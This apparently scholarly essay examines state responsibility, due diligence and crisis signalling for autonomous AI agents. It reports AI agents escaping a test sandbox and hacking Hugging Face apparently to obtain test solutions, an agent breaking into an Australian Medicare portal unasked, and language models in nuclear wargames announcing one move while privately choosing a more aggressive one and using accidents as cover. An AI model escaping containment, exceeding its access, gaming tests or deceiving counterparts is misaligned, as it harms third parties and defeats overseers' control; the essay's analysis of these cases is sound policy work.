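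Autonomous agents could still strengthen the incentive. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* discusses future systems that could carry out entire cyber campaigns of a kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months. Today, a state that wants a weak group to mount such a campaign may have to train its members, help with the planning and stay in touch, and each contact is possible evidence of control. With a sufficiently capable agent, the state could hand over the software and have no further contact with the group. In law it would have supplied a tool, even though the tool could do the planning that once required the state's own officers.

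This route has limits. If officials had already entered the targets and the goal, the software would contain something very like an instruction. Giving up control is also risky for the state. The same article warns that such agents could drift from their objectives, be compromised by an adversary's interference or resist being shut down, so the agent A gave the militia could end up in A's own networks.

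Replacing effective control with overall control would close part of the gap, but A could avoid meeting the looser test by supplying the militia and staying out of its planning. Officers who might have kept the boats away from B's ships would then have a legal reason not to get involved. Under either test, B could face a well-armed militia that nobody supervises, and its only claim over the ramming would be that A had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

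## Due diligence and private agents

The last of the four operators is a private firm on A's coast that bought the boat to guard an offshore platform. If nobody in A's government instructed, directed or controlled the firm, the ramming is not A's act. B may still have a claim that A breached its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from harming other states.

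A due diligence claim concerns A's own conduct. If A's maritime authority never inspected the firm's boats, that omission is attributable to A because the authority is a state organ, while the collision remains the firm's act. A state can meet the duty even if the harm occurs. If the authority had inspected the boat, required a locked distance limit and followed up every complaint, A would probably have met it, even though the boat hit B's ship.

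### Knowledge, capacity and reasonable measures

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Albanian waters of the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain argued that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the ICJ found the evidence insufficient, and nobody ever proved who laid them. The court still held Albania responsible. In the passage reproduced in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), it relied on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

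In the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case* (1949), Albania denied knowing about the mines. The court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens in its waters, and control of territory did not shift the burden of proof. But a victim usually can't go in and investigate, so, according to the headnote, territorial control affects which means of proof can be used. Britain could rely on circumstantial evidence if it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines.

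Albania failed to warn anyone about the mines. Even if somebody had laid them the night before, Albania had time to alert the ships, which its lookouts had seen coming. A warning would almost certainly have kept the destroyers out of the minefield, so the causal link was clear, whereas Bosnia could not prove such a link over Srebrenica. The court later awarded Britain about £844,000, though Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

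The court also held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept the strait without Albania's consent three weeks after the explosions, partly to collect evidence. A court might rule the same way against a government that broke into a foreign AI company's servers to look for an agent's logs.

The duty of due diligence also depends on whether a state can do something about the danger. When militants overran the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ found that the Iranian authorities knew the embassy needed protection and had the means to protect it, but did nothing. Capacity varies widely. A can suspend the platform firm's licence with a letter, but a poor state with two patrol boats and a long coastline could do much less about a smuggler's drone.

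In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ explained what reasonable measures involve. Argentina had complained about a mill that a Finnish company built, with Uruguay's permission, on the river between the two countries. The court said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor private as well as public operators. It must also assess a project's environmental impact beforehand if the project might do significant harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had breached its treaty duties to inform and notify, but Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had been lax about pollution, so the mill kept running.

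The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 took the same approach to greenhouse gases. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that the court based the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm on customary law and said that states owe it to the international community as a whole. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) summarises the opinion as saying that a state may be in breach if it regulates private actors inadequately. The state is then responsible for its own failure to legislate, license or supervise, but a power company's emissions are still not the state's act. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the court tied due diligence under the Paris Agreement to each state's capabilities.

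The duty in *Corfu Channel* is narrower than the one in the environmental cases. Albania had to act because it knew of a particular minefield. Uruguay had to regulate the mill before anything had gone wrong, but only because the mill threatened the environment. B would like to combine the two duties, so that A must supervise private boats in advance to prevent any serious harm to other states. Nobody has settled whether the duty to regulate in advance extends that far. If it doesn't, A is in breach only if it knew, or perhaps should have known, that this firm's boats were dangerous. If B complained to A after the first near miss, A could hardly plead ignorance later.

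### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether the due diligence duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts using information technology, but the group listed this as a voluntary norm.

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia, Norway and Japan all regard due diligence as a binding obligation online. The Dutch government derives it from sovereignty, reasoning that a state with exclusive rights over its territory must also keep that territory from being used against others. The obligation applies when a state knows or should know of an operation that violates another state's rights and has sufficiently serious consequences, which need not include physical damage. Japan supports it on practical grounds, because cyber operations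 are hard to attribute and due diligence may make the state they came from responsible even if no state carried them out.

The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal obligation that would make due diligence a general duty under international law. The United Kingdom inferred from the voluntary wording that there was not yet enough practice for a rule specific to cyberspace. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that states' cooperation against cyber threats was mostly voluntary. New Zealand was also unconvinced that the duty exists. It added that any such duty should apply only to activity a state actually knows about, and should require only reasonable steps within the state's capacity to end that activity.

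The two sides partly disagree about who has to prove what. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias argued in 2021 that no special cyber rule is needed, because existing duties to prevent harm apply whatever technology causes it. This is a good argument against Britain, which accepts that the ban on force covers cyber operations without requiring separate state practice, but a weaker one against the United States, which doubts that any general duty exists. The 2015 list doesn't prove much for either side, since governments can recommend something that the law already requires.

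Australia's official position is somewhere in between. Australia has said that a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and can stop it, "should" take reasonable steps to do so. "Should" is weaker than "must", and that choice of word became more relevant to Australia in 2026.

### Applying the duty to AI agents

Dias has since worked on AI agents at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which presents that work, says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse. It would also protect foreign companies and individuals, which goes further than *Corfu Channel*, where the court spoke of the rights of states.

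The article says that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. This is right for most private agents, but it is too broad a claim to apply to agents operated by a navy. For private agents, the more important point is the article's warning that some victims could be left without a claim, because states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm and agents may act unpredictably. It recommends that governments and companies take precautions such as testing agents before and after release, limiting what agents can access, keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions and giving victims effective remedies.

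The duty becomes more demanding if an agent can run a cyber operation for weeks without supervision. It would then make sense to apply the duty to states where such systems are developed or hosted, not only to states where somebody switches them on. Reasonable safeguards might include designing agents to obey the law that would bind a person doing the same job, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call law-following AI. Few of these obligations reach the developer directly, because international law mostly binds states. A developer that dislikes one country's rules may also be able to move to a more permissive one and cause harm from there.

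Due diligence does not cover damage that nobody could have foreseen. States could address such damage separately by accepting strict liability for high-risk operations, such as those in which a loss of control would damage critical infrastructure. They have already accepted strict liability for falling satellites. They could also agree on how to notify one another about agents that behave strangely, so that a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to admit the problem. No such agreement governed the incidents of 2026.

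### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing how good its models were at hacking, with some safety filters deliberately switched off, but had meant to keep the models inside a closed test environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it was likely to host the solutions to the test. OpenAI said it had neither instructed nor foreseen this, and had learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's announcement.

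Both companies are American, so the intrusion gave no foreign government an obvious claim. If the victim had been a ministry in B, B would have known for five days that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which country the agent came from. Neither A nor the company would have known any more than B. A duty that applies only to what a state knows would have required very little of A during that time beyond helping to investigate if B asked.

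An earlier intrusion did cross a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending on request. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Nobody had told it to break in. The agent legally belonged to a private company, and there is no sign that the US government was involved in the task.

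After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing past training and evaluation runs and found the breach. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) report that OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. They also report that agents had affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

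### What the United States knew and could have done

None of the published accounts mentions a US official who knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did. The US government was also affected by agents' actions. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI's agents had used public data from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The research lab Transluce also found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. This evidence makes it less likely that the US quietly tolerated attacks on Australia, but it doesn't show that the US exercised due diligence.

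What the United States could reasonably have done depends on the date.

| Period in 2026 | What people knew | What the United States could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Before 19 June | Experts had warned that agents might act in harmful and unexpected ways | Required laboratories to contain agents tested without safeguards |
| 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face had reported an AI intrusion from an unknown source | Investigated, and asked American laboratories whether the agents were theirs |
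| 21 July to 12 August | OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own | Asked OpenAI and its competitors to look for other victims, including foreign ones |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach, but Australia did not know of it | Warned Australia, if a reporting rule had brought the breach to Washington's attention |
| After 10 September | Services Australia had OpenAI's email | Helped Australia investigate, and required better containment |

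The 29 days from 12 August are the closest parallel to *Corfu Channel*, because OpenAI, on American territory, knew of the danger and a warning would have been easy. But the lookouts in *Corfu Channel* worked for Albania, whereas OpenAI is a private company, and a company's knowledge is no more attributable to the state than its acts are. Australia would have to argue that the United States should have known, and that it didn't because it had not required laboratories to report such things.

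*Pulp Mills* supports that argument if its duty to monitor private operators applies outside environmental law. A reporting rule was also feasible. HSF Kramer notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, although whether an incident counts depends on its consequences. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the theft of some health statistics would not have qualified.

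Even so, a claim against the United States over the breach would probably fail. The United States denies that the duty exists, and Australia's own position limits it to activity that a state knows about. The harm was also small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, as saying that the data consisted of "aggregated medical statistics" and that the agent had accessed no individual's records. Such harm would probably not meet the Dutch requirement of sufficiently serious consequences. The claim would be stronger if the agent had shut down a hospital network, and stronger still if it had done so in October, after months of publicity.

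### Australia's response

Australia directed its complaints at OpenAI. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said so to the company's chief executive. The government set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had broken Australian law. OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its handling of them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The published accounts do not report Australia accusing the United States of violating international law, though *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the breach brought more scrutiny to technology relations between the two countries.

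Australia had good reasons not to involve Washington. The United States is its main ally, the damage was minor, and the legal argument was weak. Australia would also have faced awkward questions about a government portal that anyone could have broken into and a warning that took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The government instead tried to ensure it would hear about the next incident directly. The official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify it quickly, according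 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the plan works, Australia will depend less on what the developer's home government knows or chooses to pass on.

The review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if an AI model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This is very close to due diligence, except that it binds the company and a domestic court can enforce it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The new crime would also avoid a difficulty with ordinary hacking offences. HSF Kramer notes that Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a person who intends to get access and knows that it is unauthorised, and it's unclear who that would be when an agent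 chose the target.

Australia could realistically enforce such a law against a company with staff and customers in Australia, but a developer with neither could ignore it. Australia would then need help from the developer's own government, so the dispute over whether that government owes any help would matter again.

### Does each incident raise the standard?

In June 2026 the United States could have argued that nobody expected a research agent to break into a foreign health portal, but that argument would be much harder to make now. Smalley and Greig report that Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, and the Australian review forecasts more incidents. A critic of due diligence could object that each incident makes the next more foreseeable, until every escape counts as proof that some government was careless. States would then be strictly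 liable without having agreed to it.

The objection is right that the standard rises. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed that measures diligent enough at one time may fall short later in light of new knowledge. But foreseeability affects which precautions a state must take, and doesn't require the state to guarantee that no harm occurs. A government that required sound containment, checked that laboratories had it and passed on warnings quickly could still defend itself after an escape, even if everyone had known that escapes happen.

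Due diligence depends heavily on how specifically a harm has to be foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would go after Medicare statistics. A standard that specific would make almost no AI incident foreseeable, while one that required only knowing that agents sometimes misbehave would make all of them foreseeable. A more workable test is whether the known danger called for a particular precaution. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gave agents stored copies of web pages instead. This doesn't prove that going without the block in June was unreasonable, but a government that let laboratories test agents without safeguards on the open internet in 2027 would have to explain why it had not required a similar precaution.

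In the case of the firm's boat, a single collision elsewhere in the world would not oblige A to keep every private vessel in port, but three reports of the same model cutting in on ships would probably oblige it to order an inspection. If the inspectors found the fault and A let the boats sail anyway, B would have little need to argue that the harm was foreseeable.

The more serious problem is that knowing about a danger can oblige a government to act, so it may prefer not to know. If the United States required laboratories to report every escape, it would learn of more dangers to other countries and would have to act on them or risk being in breach. A state that asked no questions could plead ignorance. Under New Zealand's version of the duty, which requires actual knowledge, that plea would usually succeed. The Dutch version also covers what a state should have known, which gives governments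 less reason to avoid finding out, but only if failing to ask counts as a failure of diligence.

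## When an act works as a signal of intent

B's government has a few hours to decide whether anyone in A wanted the collision. A's foreign ministry says it was an accident. B also has the boat's radar track, recordings of the radio traffic and accounts from crew who were on deck. Some of this evidence should change B's mind a lot and some hardly at all.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis divided such evidence into signals and indices in 1970. A signal is an act or statement meant to change what another party believes about the sender's intentions. The ministry's statement and a warning shot are both signals. A dishonest government can often send the same signal as an honest one. An index is evidence that people believe because it is hard to fake. If the radar track shows that the boat sped up and corrected its course twice before impact, B can rule out a jammed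 rudder without trusting anybody in A.

Indices can still mislead. If A's navy knows what B looks for and wants a deniable collision, it could make the boat wander for an hour first, as if a sensor had failed.

Whether the ramming was itself a signal depends on who or what chose it. If A's admiral ordered it to show that A would fight for the strait, it was a signal. If the planning software selected it, nobody in A was trying to tell B anything. B may still learn something from the collision, such as that A's navy tests its software poorly, but B would be wrong to respond to it as a threat.

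### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the sender, whether or not it is true. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) uses a standard model of bargaining before a war to explain why governments have good reason to distrust it. Let *v* be the value of the strait to A, *p* the probability that A would win a war over it, and *c* A's losses from fighting that war. A is resolved, meaning willing to fight, if *pv* − *c* > 0.

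Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 70. A government that values the strait at 200 expects to gain 30 from a war (half of 200, minus 70). A government that values it at 100 expects to lose 20 and would rather not fight. Both would like to threaten war, because if B gives way they get the strait without fighting. B doesn't know how much A values the strait, and it learns very little from a threat that both kinds of government would like to make.

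A costly signal is one that a sender without the stated intention would find too expensive to give. One of the two ways Fearon (1997) distinguished in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* is for leaders to sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops. Spending 120 to move a fleet to the strait could be worthwhile for A if it values the strait at 200, but not if it values the strait at 100, even if B then gives way.

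Leaders can instead tie their hands, which loses them nothing at first but means they lose more if they back down later. The usual example is a public threat that voters would punish a leader for abandoning. Suppose that A's leader would lose 30 by backing down. Even a government that values the strait at 100 would now fight if B resisted, since it would lose only 20 by going to war. A leader who doesn't want a war therefore has reason not to make the threat.

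Real signals often have more than one effect. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled both effects together and found that bluffing becomes possible. B therefore can't treat even an expensive show of force as proof of intent.

A loss shows resolve only if somebody with authority chose to accept it. If the software steers an autonomous boat into B's ship and the boat sinks, A has not shown that it was willing to lose the boat. The decision to send the boats at all is better evidence of what A is prepared to risk, because people made it.

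### Updating a belief about the ramming

How far a piece of evidence should move B depends on how much more probable it is if the ramming was deliberate than if it was not. That number is the likelihood ratio. The rule for using it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds are what B believed before the evidence and the posterior odds are what it should believe afterwards.

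In an example with invented numbers, B starts with a 20% belief that the ramming was deliberate, meaning that someone with authority in A ordered it. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. B then learns that the boat switched off its tracker, the radio beacon that broadcasts a vessel's position, shortly before it turned. B's analysts put the probability of that at 0.6 if the ramming was deliberate and 0.1 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, and B's belief rises to 60%.

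The table varies what the analysts know about the tracker. B starts at 20% each time.

| What B learns | Probability if deliberate | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker went off, which is rare for these boats | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% |
| Tracker went off, but the software sometimes does this by itself | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 33% |
| Tracker was off, as it nearly always is | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
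| Tracker stayed on, which is normal for these boats | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 10% |

The ministry's denial, like a tracker that is always off, gives B little evidence about whether A ordered the act. A would probably deny an order whether or not it gave one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and B's estimate should barely change.

B's conclusion also depends on its initial estimate. When tracker failure is rare, an initial estimate of 5% would rise to 24%, and one of 50% would rise to 86%. Two ministries in B could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what happened, because one trusted A less to begin with.

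When more evidence arrives, B can multiply its odds by a second ratio, but only if that ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose A's control centre doesn't answer the radio for ten minutes, and such silence is normally twice as likely after a deliberate ramming as after an accidental one. Multiplying the odds by 2 would take B from 60% to 75%. But one electrical fault could have cut off both the boat's tracker and its link to the control centre, whose staff might then have been too busy trying to restore contact to reply. In that case the silence adds much less. Counting the same fault twice is an easy mistake with software, since a single fault can produce several suspicious events at once.

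The rule is also no better than the evidence people feed into it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Its operators gave it selected data that mostly confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise.

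Whether a 60% probability that A attacked deliberately is enough for B to retaliate depends on how bad each mistake would be. If punishing A for an accident would be twice as bad as letting a deliberate attack pass, B should retaliate only if the probability is above 67%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

### What autonomy changes

The first two rows of the table show the main effect of autonomy on inference. A crewed boat's tracker rarely stops transmitting unless somebody turns it off or it breaks. An autonomous boat's tracker can stop for the same reasons, but the boat's software might also switch it off to save power, or because ships that can't see the boat are easier to follow. Each additional innocent cause makes the evidence more probable if nobody ordered the ramming, which brings the ratio closer to 1 and makes a deliberate act harder to recognise.

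B also loses the cues that a crew would give. After a collision with a crewed ship, B's captain could call the other bridge and hear whether the officer sounded shocked, or see sailors throw a line to someone in the water. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* adds that people naturally tend to see intention where there is none. B's crew may therefore say that an uncrewed boat "came for us" when it had only miscalculated a turn, and the boat has no crew whose behaviour could correct that impression.

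The boat's software can also misread a human's signal. If B's captain slows down and turns away to calm the situation, a human officer would probably understand, but the software may register only a change of speed and heading, and move the boat closer to keep station.

Speed leaves less time for this reasoning. In September 1983, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount, a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the warning was a computer error and did not pass it on. But if B's escorts return fire automatically within two seconds, B has acted before anyone has formed a belief about the ramming. Horowitz (2026) lists speed among the escalation risks of military AI, along with accidents, machine miscalculation and the bypassing of human checks on escalation. He expects nuclear-armed states to take more of these risks when they doubt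 their forces would survive a first strike.

An autonomous agent's act could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because of an act that was not meant to escalate it. Something similar happened in financial markets in 2010, when automated trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. The market recovered, but the sinking of a ship could not be reversed.

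Finally, an uncrewed boat puts none of A's sailors at risk. States have long stationed small tripwire forces where an attacker would have to kill them. These forces are convincing because the soldiers' deaths would make it politically hard for their government to stay out of the war. Sterbenz and Trager report that American drones carried out 568 strikes between 2002 and 2015 without any pilot being killed or injured. Threats made with drones may therefore seem weak.

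Sterbenz and Trager argue that this is true only against a strong opponent, because a signal has to be costly in proportion to the war it threatens. In the earlier example, government A values the strait at 100 and would lose 20 by fighting. If A could fight with uncrewed boats alone, and B could do little harm in return, the cost of war might fall from 70 to 10. A would then expect to gain 40 from fighting, and B should believe A's threat even if A has spent almost nothing to make it. But if B has missiles that can reach A's ports, the war still costs 70, however cheap the boats were. Sending more boats would then show very little, and A would have to put people in danger to be believed.

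Strong states face drawbacks too, because they risk so little by making demands that their diplomacy conveys less about how much they care. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats, which gives both sides another reason to fight. They have no data on this, and they acknowledge that machines might make war less likely by avoiding human error and panic.

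### Wargames with human players

Researchers have few real crises of this kind to study, so much of the evidence comes from exercises. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. In the game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. The results also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits the argument about lives at risk. However, replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

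One exploratory game can show that something could happen, but not how often it would. The finding about speed is still useful because it needs only one case, but comparing crewed and uncrewed forces would take many more.

A later set of RAND exercises better shows how much depends on the cause of an attack. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same scenario four times with different groups, including analysts and current and former US officials. Participants played senior advisers to the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was responsible until the second half, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

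The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and would have tried to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. For a terrorist attack, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If AI agents had gone rogue, locking down networks would have required rapid cooperation with China. The participants asked for better ways to find out who owned an AI agent and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

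Some measures made sense in every case, such as protecting command systems and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. After the ramming, B can similarly move its ships further from A's boats and put its crews on alert while its estimate is still at 60%, without deciding whether to punish anybody. These exercises can't establish what a real president would do, but a real one would very likely face the same choice.

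### Whether people forgive machines

B might believe the ramming was an accident and still want to retaliate. Just Security mentions research suggesting that national security experts in a crisis may be less inclined to escalate when a human makes an error, such as shooting down an aircraft by accident, than when an AI-directed system does. In the AI case, they would reportedly escalate mostly to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine".

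If this is right, the experts were blaming the rival for its earlier decision to let a machine choose, and were not necessarily more convinced that the rival had intended the act. B could still put the chance that A intended the ramming at 20%, while the probability B requires before retaliating falls from 67% to something much lower. A would then gain little by proving that the software was at fault.

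The finding deserves some caution because the article doesn't give the number of experts or the wording of the scenarios. The wording matters because people may react differently to a machine that kills a pilot than to one that dents a hull. Others expect autonomous systems to calm crises. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes a continuing dispute over whether the systems are not escalatory because they keep soldiers out of danger, or make unintended escalation more likely. Both sides could be right about different incidents. If B shoots down A's drone, A has no dead pilot to avenge, but if A's drone kills B's sailors, B has deaths to avenge and the use of a machine to be angry about.

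### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model wrote an assessment, predicted the rival's next move, announced what it would do, and privately chose what it would actually do. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, without seeing the other's move first.

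The models' announced and actual moves matched about 70% of the time on average. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72 to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so on only half. Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but 70% of its middle-level moves and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. A rival that trusted Claude's announcements because of its early record would have underestimated most of its moves once the stakes were higher.

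B should be wary of taking likelihood ratios from quiet periods. If A has told the truth about a hundred minor incidents, B knows how A behaves when it has little to gain by lying, but not whether A would be honest after a serious collision.

The models also misjudged one another's intentions. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to "poor self-calibration", whereas Payne considers it a deliberate strategy. In another game, a model recognized that a rival's mismatched signals could mean either deception or poor impulse control, and assumed deception. B could likewise mistake a deliberate act for a lack of control, or a lack of control for deception.

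Payne built accidents into the games. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one and informed only that model. About 86% of the games included at least one accident. Some models then tried to exploit these accidents. One model's reasoning was that its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and another's was that an accident could serve as cover for a nuclear threat it did intend.

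All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for many turns, then announced and chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation escalated to all-out war. Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for restraint. That may explain the sudden move to a nuclear campaign, but GPT-5.2 neither announced nor chose the final escalation to all-out war. Anyone who compared only the announcement with the outcome would have mistaken the difference for a lie.

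The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the accidents simulated in Payne's games could only escalate. Real errors can also de-escalate, as when a patrol boat fails to fire, loses its target or drifts home. No simulated accident made a side look milder than it was, so the results are a poor guide to how often accidents would worsen a real crisis.

### What simulations cannot show

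Language models are a doubtful stand-in for the people who would interpret the ramming. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how 107 national security experts and simulated players run by language models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. In Payne's own games, eight of the available moves were concessions, but no model made even a small one, so the games can't show how a rival would respond to a concession.

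A model's written reasoning also doesn't prove why it made a move, since the reasoning may accompany the choice without having caused it. Researchers can at least ask human players about their choices in a discussion afterwards. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* treats that discussion as essential, because much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide. The article also criticizes most human games for having too few runs, too many uncontrolled variables and no adequate baseline for comparison.

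These exercises suggest plausible errors, such as trusting a rival's record from calmer times or responding before anyone has looked at the evidence, but they can't supply the numbers in B's calculation. Payne chose how often accidents would happen, so his games can't be used to estimate how often real boats ram ships by mistake. His players also had no tracker data or wreckage, only the rival's moves and announcements. B would get better figures from watching A's boats for thousands of hours than from any wargame.

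### Autonomy as a signal of resolve

So far autonomy has mostly blurred A's intentions, but it can arguably also make them clearer, because a government chooses how much freedom to give its machines. In a 2020 RAND wargame, players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve and commitment.

The logic comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, pointed out that a driver could win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to automated nuclear weapons. A leader might hesitate to carry out a suicidal threat, but a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account. Handing the decision to a computer is therefore a way to commit to the threat. The Soviet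 Union partly automated the decision with Dead Hand. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain, including MPs, to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents read a vague threat, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either President Putin or an automated system would decide whether to launch. The MPs, a smaller group, read both versions of the nuclear threat.

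| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

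The results are mixed, and the least encouraging one for the theory comes from the MPs, the participants closest to power. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to explain backing down to voters. Neither explanation requires the MPs to have believed that Russia was more resolved.

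The survey also told respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was on. In practice, such confirmation would be hard to get. An opponent can see a driver throw a steering wheel out of the window, but an autonomy setting is a line in a file. A could announce that its boats will ram any ship that enters the strait while an officer on shore keeps a switch that stops them. Unless B can check, it has little reason to believe the announcement.

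If B can check the setting, that changes how B should interpret a collision. A ramming inside the strait would carry out a policy that A had chosen and announced, even though nobody gave an order that day. It would not count as deliberate under the definition used in the calculation, but B would be right to treat it as what A wanted. If the boat rams a ship 20 miles outside the strait, the same policy makes an error more plausible, since the boat may have miscalculated its position.

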